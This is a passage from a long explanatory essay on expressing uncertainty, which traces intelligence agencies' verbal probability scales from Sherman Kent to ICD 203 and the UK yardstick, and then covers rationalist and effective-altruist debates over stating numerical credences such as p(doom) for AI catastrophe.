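Colleagues pasted a few copies of the table on office walls, and some wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it. Kent called those who argued with him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" as a mild insult.

The poets believed that a writer on human affairs could convey only a general impression. One of them told Kent that his artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for their flavour, but Kent replied that this flavour came from the odds they suggested. A writer who says that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in mind suggests a probability that he could not justify from the evidence if he stated it openly. Kent called this fudging. He thought "serious possibility" appealed to analysts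 for the same reason: it let them sound definite without taking responsibility for a definite claim.

Kent could not answer one of the poets' arguments, which was that readers may be poets too, and a reader who takes in only the general drift of a text will miss the exact meaning a mathematician has worked to put there. He admitted this was true and added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." In later experiments with the IPCC's phrases, most readers never opened the definitions, which supports the poets on this point.

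The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Military attachés graded reports on a six-point scale on which "possibly true" came third, between "probably true" and "doubtful". Photo interpreters used "possible" for an identification that was more likely than any other, which Kent's scale would call "probable". A research project labelled some enemy units "firm", and when Kent questioned its staff, they admitted this meant 90–95%. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and instead kept reminding his associates about their wording.

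### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Kent's table had been circulating for years when the US military made a similar mistake with higher stakes. In 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30%, but their written report said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell this episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, drawing on Wyden's 1979 history.

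On Kent's table, 30% is "probably not", and it is hard to imagine Kennedy being encouraged by "the plan will probably not succeed". According to Wyden, Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. A figure might not have stopped the invasion, because presidents approve risky plans for many reasons, and a 30% chance of removing Castro might have seemed worth taking. But Kennedy would at least have known how risky his advisers thought the plan was.

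### When the Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages

In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, began an experiment with numerical probabilities, which Marchio (2014) reconstructs in *If the Weatherman Can*. Senior defence officials, especially the deputy secretary Robert Ellsworth, had complained for years about phrases such as "it is believed". Two DIA directors, Lieutenant Generals Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, shared their frustration. Graham had worked under Kent and adopted his vocabulary, and Wilson asked why analysts could not use percentages if weather forecasters could.

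DIA analysts put a percentage beside selected judgements to show how likely each was to be right, and a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said they increased their trust in the judgements, but few saw any use for the letters. In July 1976 the agency dropped the letters and began attaching percentages to every major judgement in its short daily notices. The practice continued until at least August 1977, and probably for two more years in some form.

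Marchio found no document explaining why the practice ended, but he suggests several causes. Ellsworth and Wilson both left in 1977. Readers outside the Pentagon had never shown much interest, and when CIA researchers interviewed 97 producers and users of intelligence that year, none mentioned the numerical scales as something to copy. Analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was. Don Mathis, who had written some of the notices, also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgements proved right.

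Mathis's point matters most for AI. Weather forecasters can learn how often their 70% forecasts come true, because they find out the next day whether it rained. An agency that states 70% and never checks the outcomes has numbers that are easy to compare, but it can't know whether its 70% should have been 50%.

Most estimates went back to using words instead of numbers, and in the early 1980s a senior official who had reread Kent remarked that the poets were winning again. But at least four national estimates between 1992 and 1994, on subjects including Croatia, Iraq and Russia, gave odds or percentages for a key judgement.

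### Iraq and the official scales

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Friedman and colleagues quote the agencies as writing "we assess" that Baghdad had resumed making chemical weapons such as mustard and sarin, and "we judge" that all key parts of its biological weapons programme were active. The search after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. Critics objected that readers could see from such verbs that a claim was uncertain, but not how uncertain. Kent's list had put "we believe" and "we estimate" in the same row as "probable", at about 75%, and he expected "we judge" to join them. Read that way, "we judge" would have meant roughly a one-in-four chance that the claim was wrong.

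Stating a probability might not have prevented the error, since an estimate of 90% would have been clear but still mistaken. A percentage would have helped only if some analysts privately felt well short of certain, and the estimate's verbs don't show whether any did. A presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005 gave most weight to the analysts' unstated assumptions, though it also called for routine ways of "quantifying uncertainty", according to Marchio.

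In 2005, the agencies first responded by starting to print a box in national estimates that explained their vocabulary. They reserved "might" for cases in which analysts could not assess the likelihood, which kept something of Kent's rule on "possible". They defined "we cannot rule out" as describing an unlikely or remote event whose consequences were serious enough to mention. A reader trained in US intelligence would therefore have taken OpenAI's "cannot rule out" to mean that the company thought Astra was unlikely to have Critical capability.

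In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, that law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of rules for all US analysts first issued in 2007. In January 2015 the Director of National Intelligence signed a new version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which contains a scale of seven probability bands. Analysts must choose from one of two sets of phrases for these bands, and the directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets. Later amendments, on matters such as training and the handling of complaints, have not changed the scale.

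British analysts use a seven-band scale called the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out.

| US phrases | US range | UK phrase | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
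| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The American bands meet at their edges, so an analyst who thinks an event is exactly 20% likely may call it "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, which show that the limits are approximate but leave no phrase for 7% or for an even chance. "Realistic possibility" would have dismayed Kent, because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility". Someone who sees the phrase without its definition could read it as loosely as the public reads "real possibility".

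Neither scale is much use for the low probabilities that divide people on AI. The lowest American band runs from 1% to 5%, so an analyst who thinks a disaster has one chance in 10,000 has no phrase for it. She will probably write "almost no chance", as she would for one chance in 100. The lowest British band officially covers both. Yet the American scale uses different words for 44% and 46%, whose odds differ by less than a tenth. That division may suit questions about whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold, but for extinction it has the same defect as the IPCC's scale.

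The scales also differ. Hinton's 10–20% would be "very unlikely" in a US report, "highly unlikely" in a British one and "unlikely" in the IPCC's table. On the US scale, "unlikely" starts at 20%.

### Likelihood and confidence

Both governments also ask analysts to state their confidence in an estimate separately from its probability. Friedman and colleagues explain the difference with a coin. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence, because they know how coins behave. An analyst may also give a coup a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because she has two unreliable informants and expects to revise the figure when she hears from a third.

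British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, after considering the information, the method and how fast the situation is changing. Under their guidance, the rating can also indicate how easily a judgement could change. Philosophers call this the resilience of a credence, or how little someone expects it to move when new evidence arrives. The American directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't mistake one for the other.

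In practice, agencies have not always used their standard probability terms. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which included a glossary of fourteen such terms but used none of them in its key judgements. It stated instead that the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump, and that the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader would naturally take this to mean that the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely to be true, but under the official definitions the agencies might have given it the same probability and differed only about the quality of the evidence.

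Public estimates of AI catastrophe rarely include such a rating. Hinton gave a verbal version of one when he remarked that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. He could put it more briefly as "10%, low confidence", and listeners would then know not to be surprised if he said 20% next year.

### Why officials stopped at words

An agency that defines "likely" as 55–80% could print that range, or a single figure, in the sentence itself, but officials have usually refused. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The British guidance gives almost the same reason, that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% might make them look overly precise. Friedman and colleagues also quote Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook many students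 of intelligence read. He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and concludes that an analyst who chooses between them is relying on gut feeling.

Another argument for vagueness is that, because experts are often overconfident, an analyst's vague phrase may do less damage than a precise figure that is too extreme.

Reformers reply that the official scales already attach numbers to the words, so an analyst who worries about looking too exact can write the whole range. Vague words can also create false impressions, as a phrase with no number in it did for Kennedy. Friedman and colleagues argue that evidence can settle Lowenthal's question. If events that forecasters put at 70% happen more often than those they put at 60%, then the difference is meaningful, whatever feeling produced it. They tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment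 Project, a large forecasting tournament, and found that rounding the numbers to the official phrases made the forecasts less accurate.

Marchio reports that in 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged the agencies to attach numerical probabilities whenever possible, because without them analysts could neither explain their conclusions clearly nor check their accuracy over time. A 2014 draft revision of Directive 203 would have let analysts choose between numbers and words. The version signed in 2015 lists percentages beneath the phrases for likelihood but instructs analysts to use a set of "terms".

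The reformers' argument is strongest against the officials' objection about analysts. Other researchers have tested the separate claim that numbers mislead readers, in experiments on officials. Forecasters also get many chances to learn the difference between 60% and 70%, because both probabilities are common in politics, but nobody has had that kind of practice with the difference between a 1% and a 3% chance of human extinction.

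### The Canadian unit

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which supplies analysis to the country's leaders, put numbers on its routine judgements for years and kept enough of a record for researchers to score them. The scored forecasts came from its teams on the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014). One of the researchers gave examples in the magazine Policy Options. One analyst wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Another wrote that distrust between a country and an armed group was "almost certain [9/10]" to stop them from forming a stronger alliance.

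Alan Barnes, a former member of the Secretariat, has described analysts' resistance to numbers. According to his account, summarised in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018), they thought it too hard to calculate a figure for events of this kind and worried that a figure would mislead. American analysts had raised the same objections in the 1970s.

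Barnes and the psychologist David Mandel then scored the accuracy of 1,514 of the forecasts, taken from about six years of reports, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). The forecasts had very good calibration, meaning that events happened about as often as the analysts' probabilities implied. They also had very good discrimination, meaning that analysts tended to give higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

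The result surprised people who knew the earlier research, in which political experts had done poorly. Philip Tetlock, who had done much of that research, and his colleague Barbara Mellers welcomed the Canadian findings. But in *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) worried that the two groups weren't comparable, because analysts who choose their own questions may pick easier ones than a researcher would set. Mandel and Barnes had found better discrimination on the easier forecasts.

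A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, addressed this worry. It covered 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, of which 2,013 used probability words that could be translated into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the study found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason. The analysts were also underconfident, in that events they called likely happened more often than the word implied. Vague wording might help to correct the opposite fault, overconfidence.

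The follow-up gives the poets some support, because it shows that researchers can score words too, provided that everybody agrees what each word means. But they had to translate the words into numbers to score them. Neither study shows how well anyone can judge a 0.1% risk, since the published examples give figures in tenths and concern ordinary events in regional politics. The studies are relevant to AI because they show that figures based on professional judgement, without a statistical model, can be accurate on questions that will be settled within a few months.

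Few agencies have copied the exercise. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about ten years of the Canadian work and reports that most intelligence organisations still don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how accurate they are.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

American analysts still work under the 2015 scale, at least on paper. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article by a former analyst published in The Cipher Brief while Tulsi Gabbard was Director of National Intelligence, claims that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst had written or edited used the scale. It says analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without thinking about the bands. This is one person's experience, but it fits the 2017 assessment. The article proposes four bands instead of seven,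 arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, so not all the pressure for change is towards greater precision. Another Cipher Brief article argues for wider reform, complaining mainly that the directive ranks usefulness to decision-makers too low among its standards.

Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, republished in March 2025, a judgement should be falsifiable and should contain a hypothesis, a "verbal probability" and a timeframe. Most p(doom) figures in circulation would not meet the standards for a hypothesis and a timeframe. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's analytical branch, has also used the probability yardstick's phrases, such as "realistic possibility", in its public updates on Russia's war in Ukraine, and has published an explanation of them.

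The UK government uses percentages when it needs to compare different dangers. Its National Risk Register covers accidents and natural hazards as well as terrorism and cyber attacks. Officials assess the likelihood of deliberate attacks with the intelligence yardstick, but under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* they express the result as a percentage so that they can plot a terrorist attack on the same chart as a flood.

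## How did stating numerical credences become a habit among rationalists and effective altruists?

Most intelligence agencies settled for expressing probabilities in words with official definitions. People who write "10%" for an AI catastrophe usually learned to do so among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that formed largely online. Rationalists try to improve their own thinking using probability theory and research on human error. In the late 2000s they gathered on Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, and then on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Both groups took AI catastrophe seriously long before most people did. Some members defended putting numbers on such beliefs, while others, including Yudkowsky, criticised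 it sharply.

### Beliefs as bets

The habit rests on the Bayesian view that probabilities are credences, which Yudkowsky took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. On this view, a person who is unsure whether something will happen already has a credence in it, even if she has never put a number on it.

Bets can show that a person's credences are inconsistent. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't, and will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Because her credences add up to 120%, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.20, and she will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

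Consistent credences can still be badly wrong, so rationalists also cared about calibration. Yudkowsky's test for an extreme probability was to imagine making a million statements with the same authority as the claim in question and ask whether only one would be false.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out in *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that these theorems don't require anyone to write down a number. They imply only that sensible people act as if they had probabilities and values and were maximising expected value. Rationalists disagreed from the start about whether people should state those probabilities.

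### "Numbers should come from numbers"

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (23 July 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the laws of probability always hold, but people often can't do the calculations. A baseball player who tried to compute a probability for every spot where the ball might land would miss the catch. His brain has better methods that use no words or numbers.

Yudkowsky advised against stating probabilities that didn't come from a numerical procedure, because someone who translates a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" has no reason to expect such events to happen one time in a thousand. He granted that making up numbers could expose mistakes, such as rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, but thought that otherwise it mostly fooled people into believing they were more Bayesian than they were.

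His example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start up. At a conference on global catastrophic risks, a speaker had argued that the physicists' proof of its safety might contain an error. The speaker put both the chance of an error and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if there was one at 1 in 1,000 or more. Multiplying the two gives at least a one in a million chance of destroying the world.

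Yudkowsky accepted the worry that the physicists might be wrong, but he objected to the figures. He thought they made shaky reasoning look authoritative and distracted from the general rule behind it, which would ban any experiment whose safety argument might contain a mistake. They also implied that another physics paper could lower the risk, when he thought the speaker would have given the same figures whatever physicists published. He gave that last claim a probability of 75%, apparently as a joke.

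He admitted that his beliefs about the collider were inconsistent. A machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him far more than the collider did, yet he doubted that he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He preferred living with the inconsistency to picking a number that would hide it, and said this was why he used words such as "maybe" and "probably" in his writing.

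The criticism is strongest where no evidence could change the numbers. But invented figures can also help people who disagree with them. A physicist who thinks 1 in 1,000 is far too high for the second step can explain why, but he would have nothing to dispute if told only "who knows what might happen?"

LessWrong readers later reread Yudkowsky's early essays in a series of daily "reruns". In the thread for this one, *[SEQ RERUN] When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, a reader remarked that much of the material had been novel and somewhat controversial when Yudkowsky wrote it, and that most of it was now taken for granted. His caution about numbers seems to have been an exception to that acceptance.

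### Scott Alexander's defence of invented numbers

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist, published the best-known defence of the practice, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He describes a class at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, in which the instructor asked students to suppose that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. One student protested that he had no idea whether his computer would break and would be making the number up. Alexander replies that even a made-up 5% reflects the student's knowledge that computers seldom break in any given month. Even if the true figure is 20%, the guess is more informative than no estimate.

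People who don't make up a number usually judge by feel instead, and Alexander argues that these judgements can be much further off. He cites a standard problem about mammograms. In its usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance (8 in 103) of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%.

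Suppose a doctor can't remember how common the cancer is and guesses 3%, three times the true rate. The same calculation gives her 24 true positives and about 93 false ones, so a positive test means about a 20% chance of cancer. That is wrong, but much closer to the correct 7.8% than the 80% her colleagues reach by intuition. Alexander adds that people relying on intuition can ignore scale altogether, citing an experiment in which participants would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

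He advised people to consult both arithmetic and intuition. A person who trusts made-up numbers completely can be talked into giving everything to a cult that promises a large enough reward, and common sense is good at avoiding that.

One of his readers said that anyone who invents numbers should also vary them and check whether the conclusion changes. Another thought this requirement would put people off using numbers at all, and suggested distrusting only surprising conclusions that depend on a probability below 1 in 10,000. James Goulding raised the problem of false precision. If a man says that his computer has a "fairly small" chance of breaking down, listeners understand that he hasn't looked into it, but if he says 0.05, they may think he got the number from a technical manual. Goulding thought people ordinarily used numbers for well-founded probabilities and words for shaky ones,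 which let listeners judge how easily the speaker might change his mind. He thought listeners could no longer judge this if the speaker used numbers for everything.

Alexander accepted that people should clearly label made-up numbers as made up, and that a doctor who told a patient a guessed prevalence as fact would be claiming to know something she did not. These concessions matter because his main argument is about how to reach a conclusion, while the case for giving a p(doom) is about what to tell other people. His best example also favours the method, because the doctor knows the test's error rates and the right formula and has to invent only one input. Estimates of AI catastrophe are closer to the collider example, in which the speaker invented every input. In 2024 Alexander defended giving probabilities for events that have no frequencies.

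### Karnofsky on guesses about charity

Effective altruists had a practical reason to use numbers, because they wanted to compare very different ways of doing good. They could compare a vaccination programme with a long-shot research project by calculating the expected value of each, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. But Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, argued against relying on such estimates in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

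His target was people who chose charities by a formula whose inputs were mostly guesses. He thought they should adjust the result towards a "prior", meaning what they would have expected before doing the calculation, and that the rougher the calculation, the larger the adjustment should be. The standard formula for bell-shaped uncertainty shows how this works:

adjusted estimate = prior + *w* × (calculated estimate − prior), where *w* = *P* / (*P* + *E*)

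*P* is the variance of the prior (the square of its standard deviation) and *E* is the variance of the calculation's error. In an invented example, charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and a calculation gives a figure of 100 units for one charity. If the calculation's error also has a standard deviation of 1, *w* is one half and the adjusted estimate is 50.5. If the error has a standard deviation of 100, *w* is about 1 in 10,000 and the adjusted estimate is 1.01, barely above the typical charity's 1 unit. Karnofsky thought people could rarely make this adjustment with an explicit formula and would usually have to rely on judgement.

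A related problem affects anyone who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and those are the most likely to be picked, so the chosen option will usually turn out worse than estimated. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) traces the formal account to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler, and concludes that trying to understand all uncertainty through precise probabilities is a mistake.

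Karnofsky developed his own position in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means breaking a decision into steps, making a best guess about each and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several perspectives, such as expert opinion, past experience and the explicit calculation, and limiting the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain, however extreme its conclusion.

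He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. His imaginary sequence thinker discounts the space charity's estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other doubts. Together these discounts cut the estimate by a factor of 8,000, but it was originally so large that the space charity still comes out ahead. The cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in the space charity's favour but chooses the vaccine charity.

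Karnofsky's other example was Hanson's argument for paying to have one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival. It had ten steps, each with a probability of 50–80%, which multiply to between 0.1% and 11%. If one step's probability was actually 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had left out a step that unlikely, the overall probability would be at most about one in a million.

Karnofsky's worry was about how people make decisions, not about whether they state their probabilities. He thought sequence thinking was better for discussion because it makes assumptions visible, and he suspected that the world had too little of it. In his view, someone can reasonably put a number on each step, publish all the numbers, and then give the result little weight when deciding what to do.

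He also named a quality that a single number doesn't show, "robustness", which is close to resilience. A simple calculation treats a 50% chance that a charity fails for some unforeseen reason the same as a 50% chance that a coin lands heads, though only the coin's probability is robust.

### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs and is now called Coefficient Giving, turned these ideas into advice for its writers. In *Reasoning Transparency*, its researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2017) asked authors to say how confident they were in each major claim and what support they had for it, so that readers could judge how far to change their minds.

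Muehlhauser thought words such as "likely" were often good enough, but he recommended probabilities when a claim was worth the effort, partly because readers interpret words like "plausible" differently. In the main text of his report on treatments for insomnia, for example, he called his list of research reviews "fairly complete". He explained in a footnote that he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind.

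One of his examples was Open Philanthropy's statement that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Readers could learn both what Open Philanthropy believed and how firmly. A reader who distrusted the 10% would know that Open Philanthropy would be much more surprised to lower its estimate below 1% than below 10%.

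Muehlhauser applied the same standard to himself. When he estimated the probability that cows, chickens and other species are conscious, he told readers that he had little reason to think his judgements were well calibrated, and that he could not fully explain why his brain had produced those numbers rather than others. These caveats answer Goulding's objection about false precision, but they take several sentences, and people tend to drop them when they repeat the number.

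### Ord and Carlsmith apply the habit to AI

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord brought the practice to a wide readership with *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that since the last century humanity's power to destroy its own future has outgrown its wisdom. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of several dangers, and ranked AI against pandemics and other risks. He put the chance from "unaligned" AI at about 1 in 10. He counted extinction, a collapse with no recovery and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes.

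Ord gave figures for existential risk because he thought words were too open to interpretation. According to the blog post *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, he wrote that a "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. Kent had made the same complaint about calling a Soviet invasion a "serious possibility".

Ord also gave some of the reasoning behind his estimate for AI. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI had about a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If the risk is close to zero without such systems, his 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe with them. Readers who disagree with his estimate can then identify which of the two probabilities they reject.

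The geneticist was unconvinced, objecting that Ord had no way to calculate such figures and often didn't explain his reasoning. For example, the geneticist said Ord gave no justification for his estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had a 10–50% chance of ending in nuclear war. The range also seemed to rule out 9% and 51%, and did not show whether Ord thought its middle was more likely than its ends. "Grave risk" might therefore be as accurate as anyone could honestly be. Ord could answer the complaint about the range by saying how sure he was that it contained the truth, as Muehlhauser did. The complaint about missing reasons is harder to answer, because a reader who does not know where a number came from cannot tell which evidence should change it.

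MichaelA, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who admired the book, welcomed the figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* because they made it easier to see where he disagreed with Ord. But Ord had written that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and MichaelA thought this sounded remarkably certain for such a subject. A commenter suggested that Ord may have meant only that he had the order of magnitude right, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can put an estimate off by a factor of up to about 3.2, the square root of ten.

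MichaelA also could not tell what the 1 in 10 estimate covered. It might include only AI systems that seize control against everyone's wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious owner. If it left out some serious dangers, the total risk from AI would be above 1 in 10.

Joseph Carlsmith showed more of his working than Ord did. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy gave a probability for each of the six steps in its argument. He later raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual steps can produce a shift that large. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, would double the result.

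Karnofsky's warning about chains applies here, but the error could go in either direction. Carlsmith's figure is too high if he left out a necessary step, and too low as an estimate of total risk if a catastrophe could happen without one of his steps. Readers can at least look for either mistake, which they could not do if he had written only that the risk was "significant".

### Yudkowsky against p(doom)

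Yudkowsky came to dislike what the habit had turned into. In a thread on X, which the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading invented dates for the arrival of advanced AI at parties, only for them to trade p(doom) instead. He gave five objections:

1. The useful figure is the probability of doom given some course of action, and p(doom) leaves the action out.
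2. People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how events will unfold.
3. The numbers are rough guesses at log-odds, and forcing intuitions into that form may damage them.
4. Most people lack the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to give a meaningful answer.
5. The number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts that should produce it.

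Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, every tenfold change in the odds is the same distance, so going from 1:1,000 to 1:100 is as big a step as going from 1:10 to even odds.

A LessWrong user called Orthonormal replied that p(doom) was a predictable result of "Death with Dignity", an April Fools' Day post in which Yudkowsky wrote about humanity's chances of survival in log-odds. Yudkowsky denied this, saying the post was about fighting to change the log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. Another commenter supported him, recalling that people in the San Francisco Bay Area were already asking one another for their p(doom) before the post appeared. The author who reproduced the thread blamed a culture Yudkowsky had helped build, in which people put probabilities on things. Lists of p(doom) figures, including the one that Grey and Segerie reprint, still give his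 as above 95%.

Other insiders shared his unease. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he was not confident in it and thought asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they were. One commenter kept numbers out of LessWrong posts because if a post included one, about half the discussion would be about it. The commenter also compared a credence to an average. Two people who both report an average of seven will assume they agree, even if they averaged completely different things, so exchanging the numbers can leave them worse informed.

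Defenders of stating a number answered that it made claims clearer and let people check beliefs against one another. One wanted Yudkowsky to explain why these benefits did not outweigh the harm. Another routinely estimated the risk of an AI takeover under various conditions when thinking about how to prevent one, and could not see why a person with such strong opinions on the subject would refuse to give an overall probability. That reply doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's first objection, because this commenter found conditional estimates the most valuable.

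Yudkowsky proposed asking instead what minimum policy would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters found this hard to answer too. They asked whose policy he meant, and why one policy should be both necessary and sufficient when several partial measures might work together. They also asked how far the risk would have to fall before extinction counted as "prevented", which can hardly be answered without a probability.

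The LessWrong post argued for keeping the number but changing how people give it. It recommended that most people say "somewhere between X and Y%", because a percentage range avoids the misunderstandings that "probably" causes without claiming more precision than they have. It also recommended separating the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon and with present techniques from the chance of doom overall. A commenter warned that developers will probably use different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the conditional figure may be much too high, and people may mistake it for a forecast.

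## How much disagreement do shared warnings about AI conceal?

Hundreds of people signed the best-known joint warning about AI, which gives no probability of catastrophe. Readers may assume that the signers agree about the danger, as Sherman Kent once assumed that his board agreed on what "serious possibility" meant. People who favour numbers argue that a figure from each signer would expose the disagreement. It would, but a long debate among forecasters and a study of podcast interviews suggest that figures alone reveal little about why people disagree.

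### What the signers agreed to

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence, for experts and public figures to sign. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

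The organisers hoped to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that each expert would know that the others did too. The news site TechYes reports that the organisers trimmed the sentence to make it as widely acceptable as possible.

A signer of the statement accepts that AI might cause human extinction and that preventing this deserves attention on the scale given to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability or date, and "mitigating" could mean anything from funding research to halting development.

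In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence with a much more definite demand. Its signers, again including Hinton and Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Their credences are no easier to infer, because the preamble lists worries ranging from lost livelihoods and liberties to extinction, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign for other reasons. The signers also don't define "safely", so one who would accept a remaining risk of 1% and one who would accept only one in a million could both sign, though they would lift the ban under different conditions.

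### The numbers behind one sentence

Probability estimates are in public circulation for at least two of the first people to sign the 2023 sentence. Hinton's, from the autumn of 2026, are 10% for extinction within a decade and 10–20% over the coming decades. The figure listed for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is 10–25%, with no event or date, so it may not refer to extinction. The highest of these figures is 2.5 times the lowest, which suggests that the sentence concealed little disagreement, but this compares only two of hundreds of signatories.

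People much further apart than Hinton and Amodei could honestly have signed the same sentence. AI Impacts lists these estimates from 2023, the year it appeared:

| Person | Event | Period | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | The race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction | None given | 2% |
| Katja Grace, AI researcher | A bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour | None given | 19% |
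| Peter Wildeford, forecaster | Existential catastrophe, in several scenarios | None given | 22% |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | An "AI coup" | None given | 25% |
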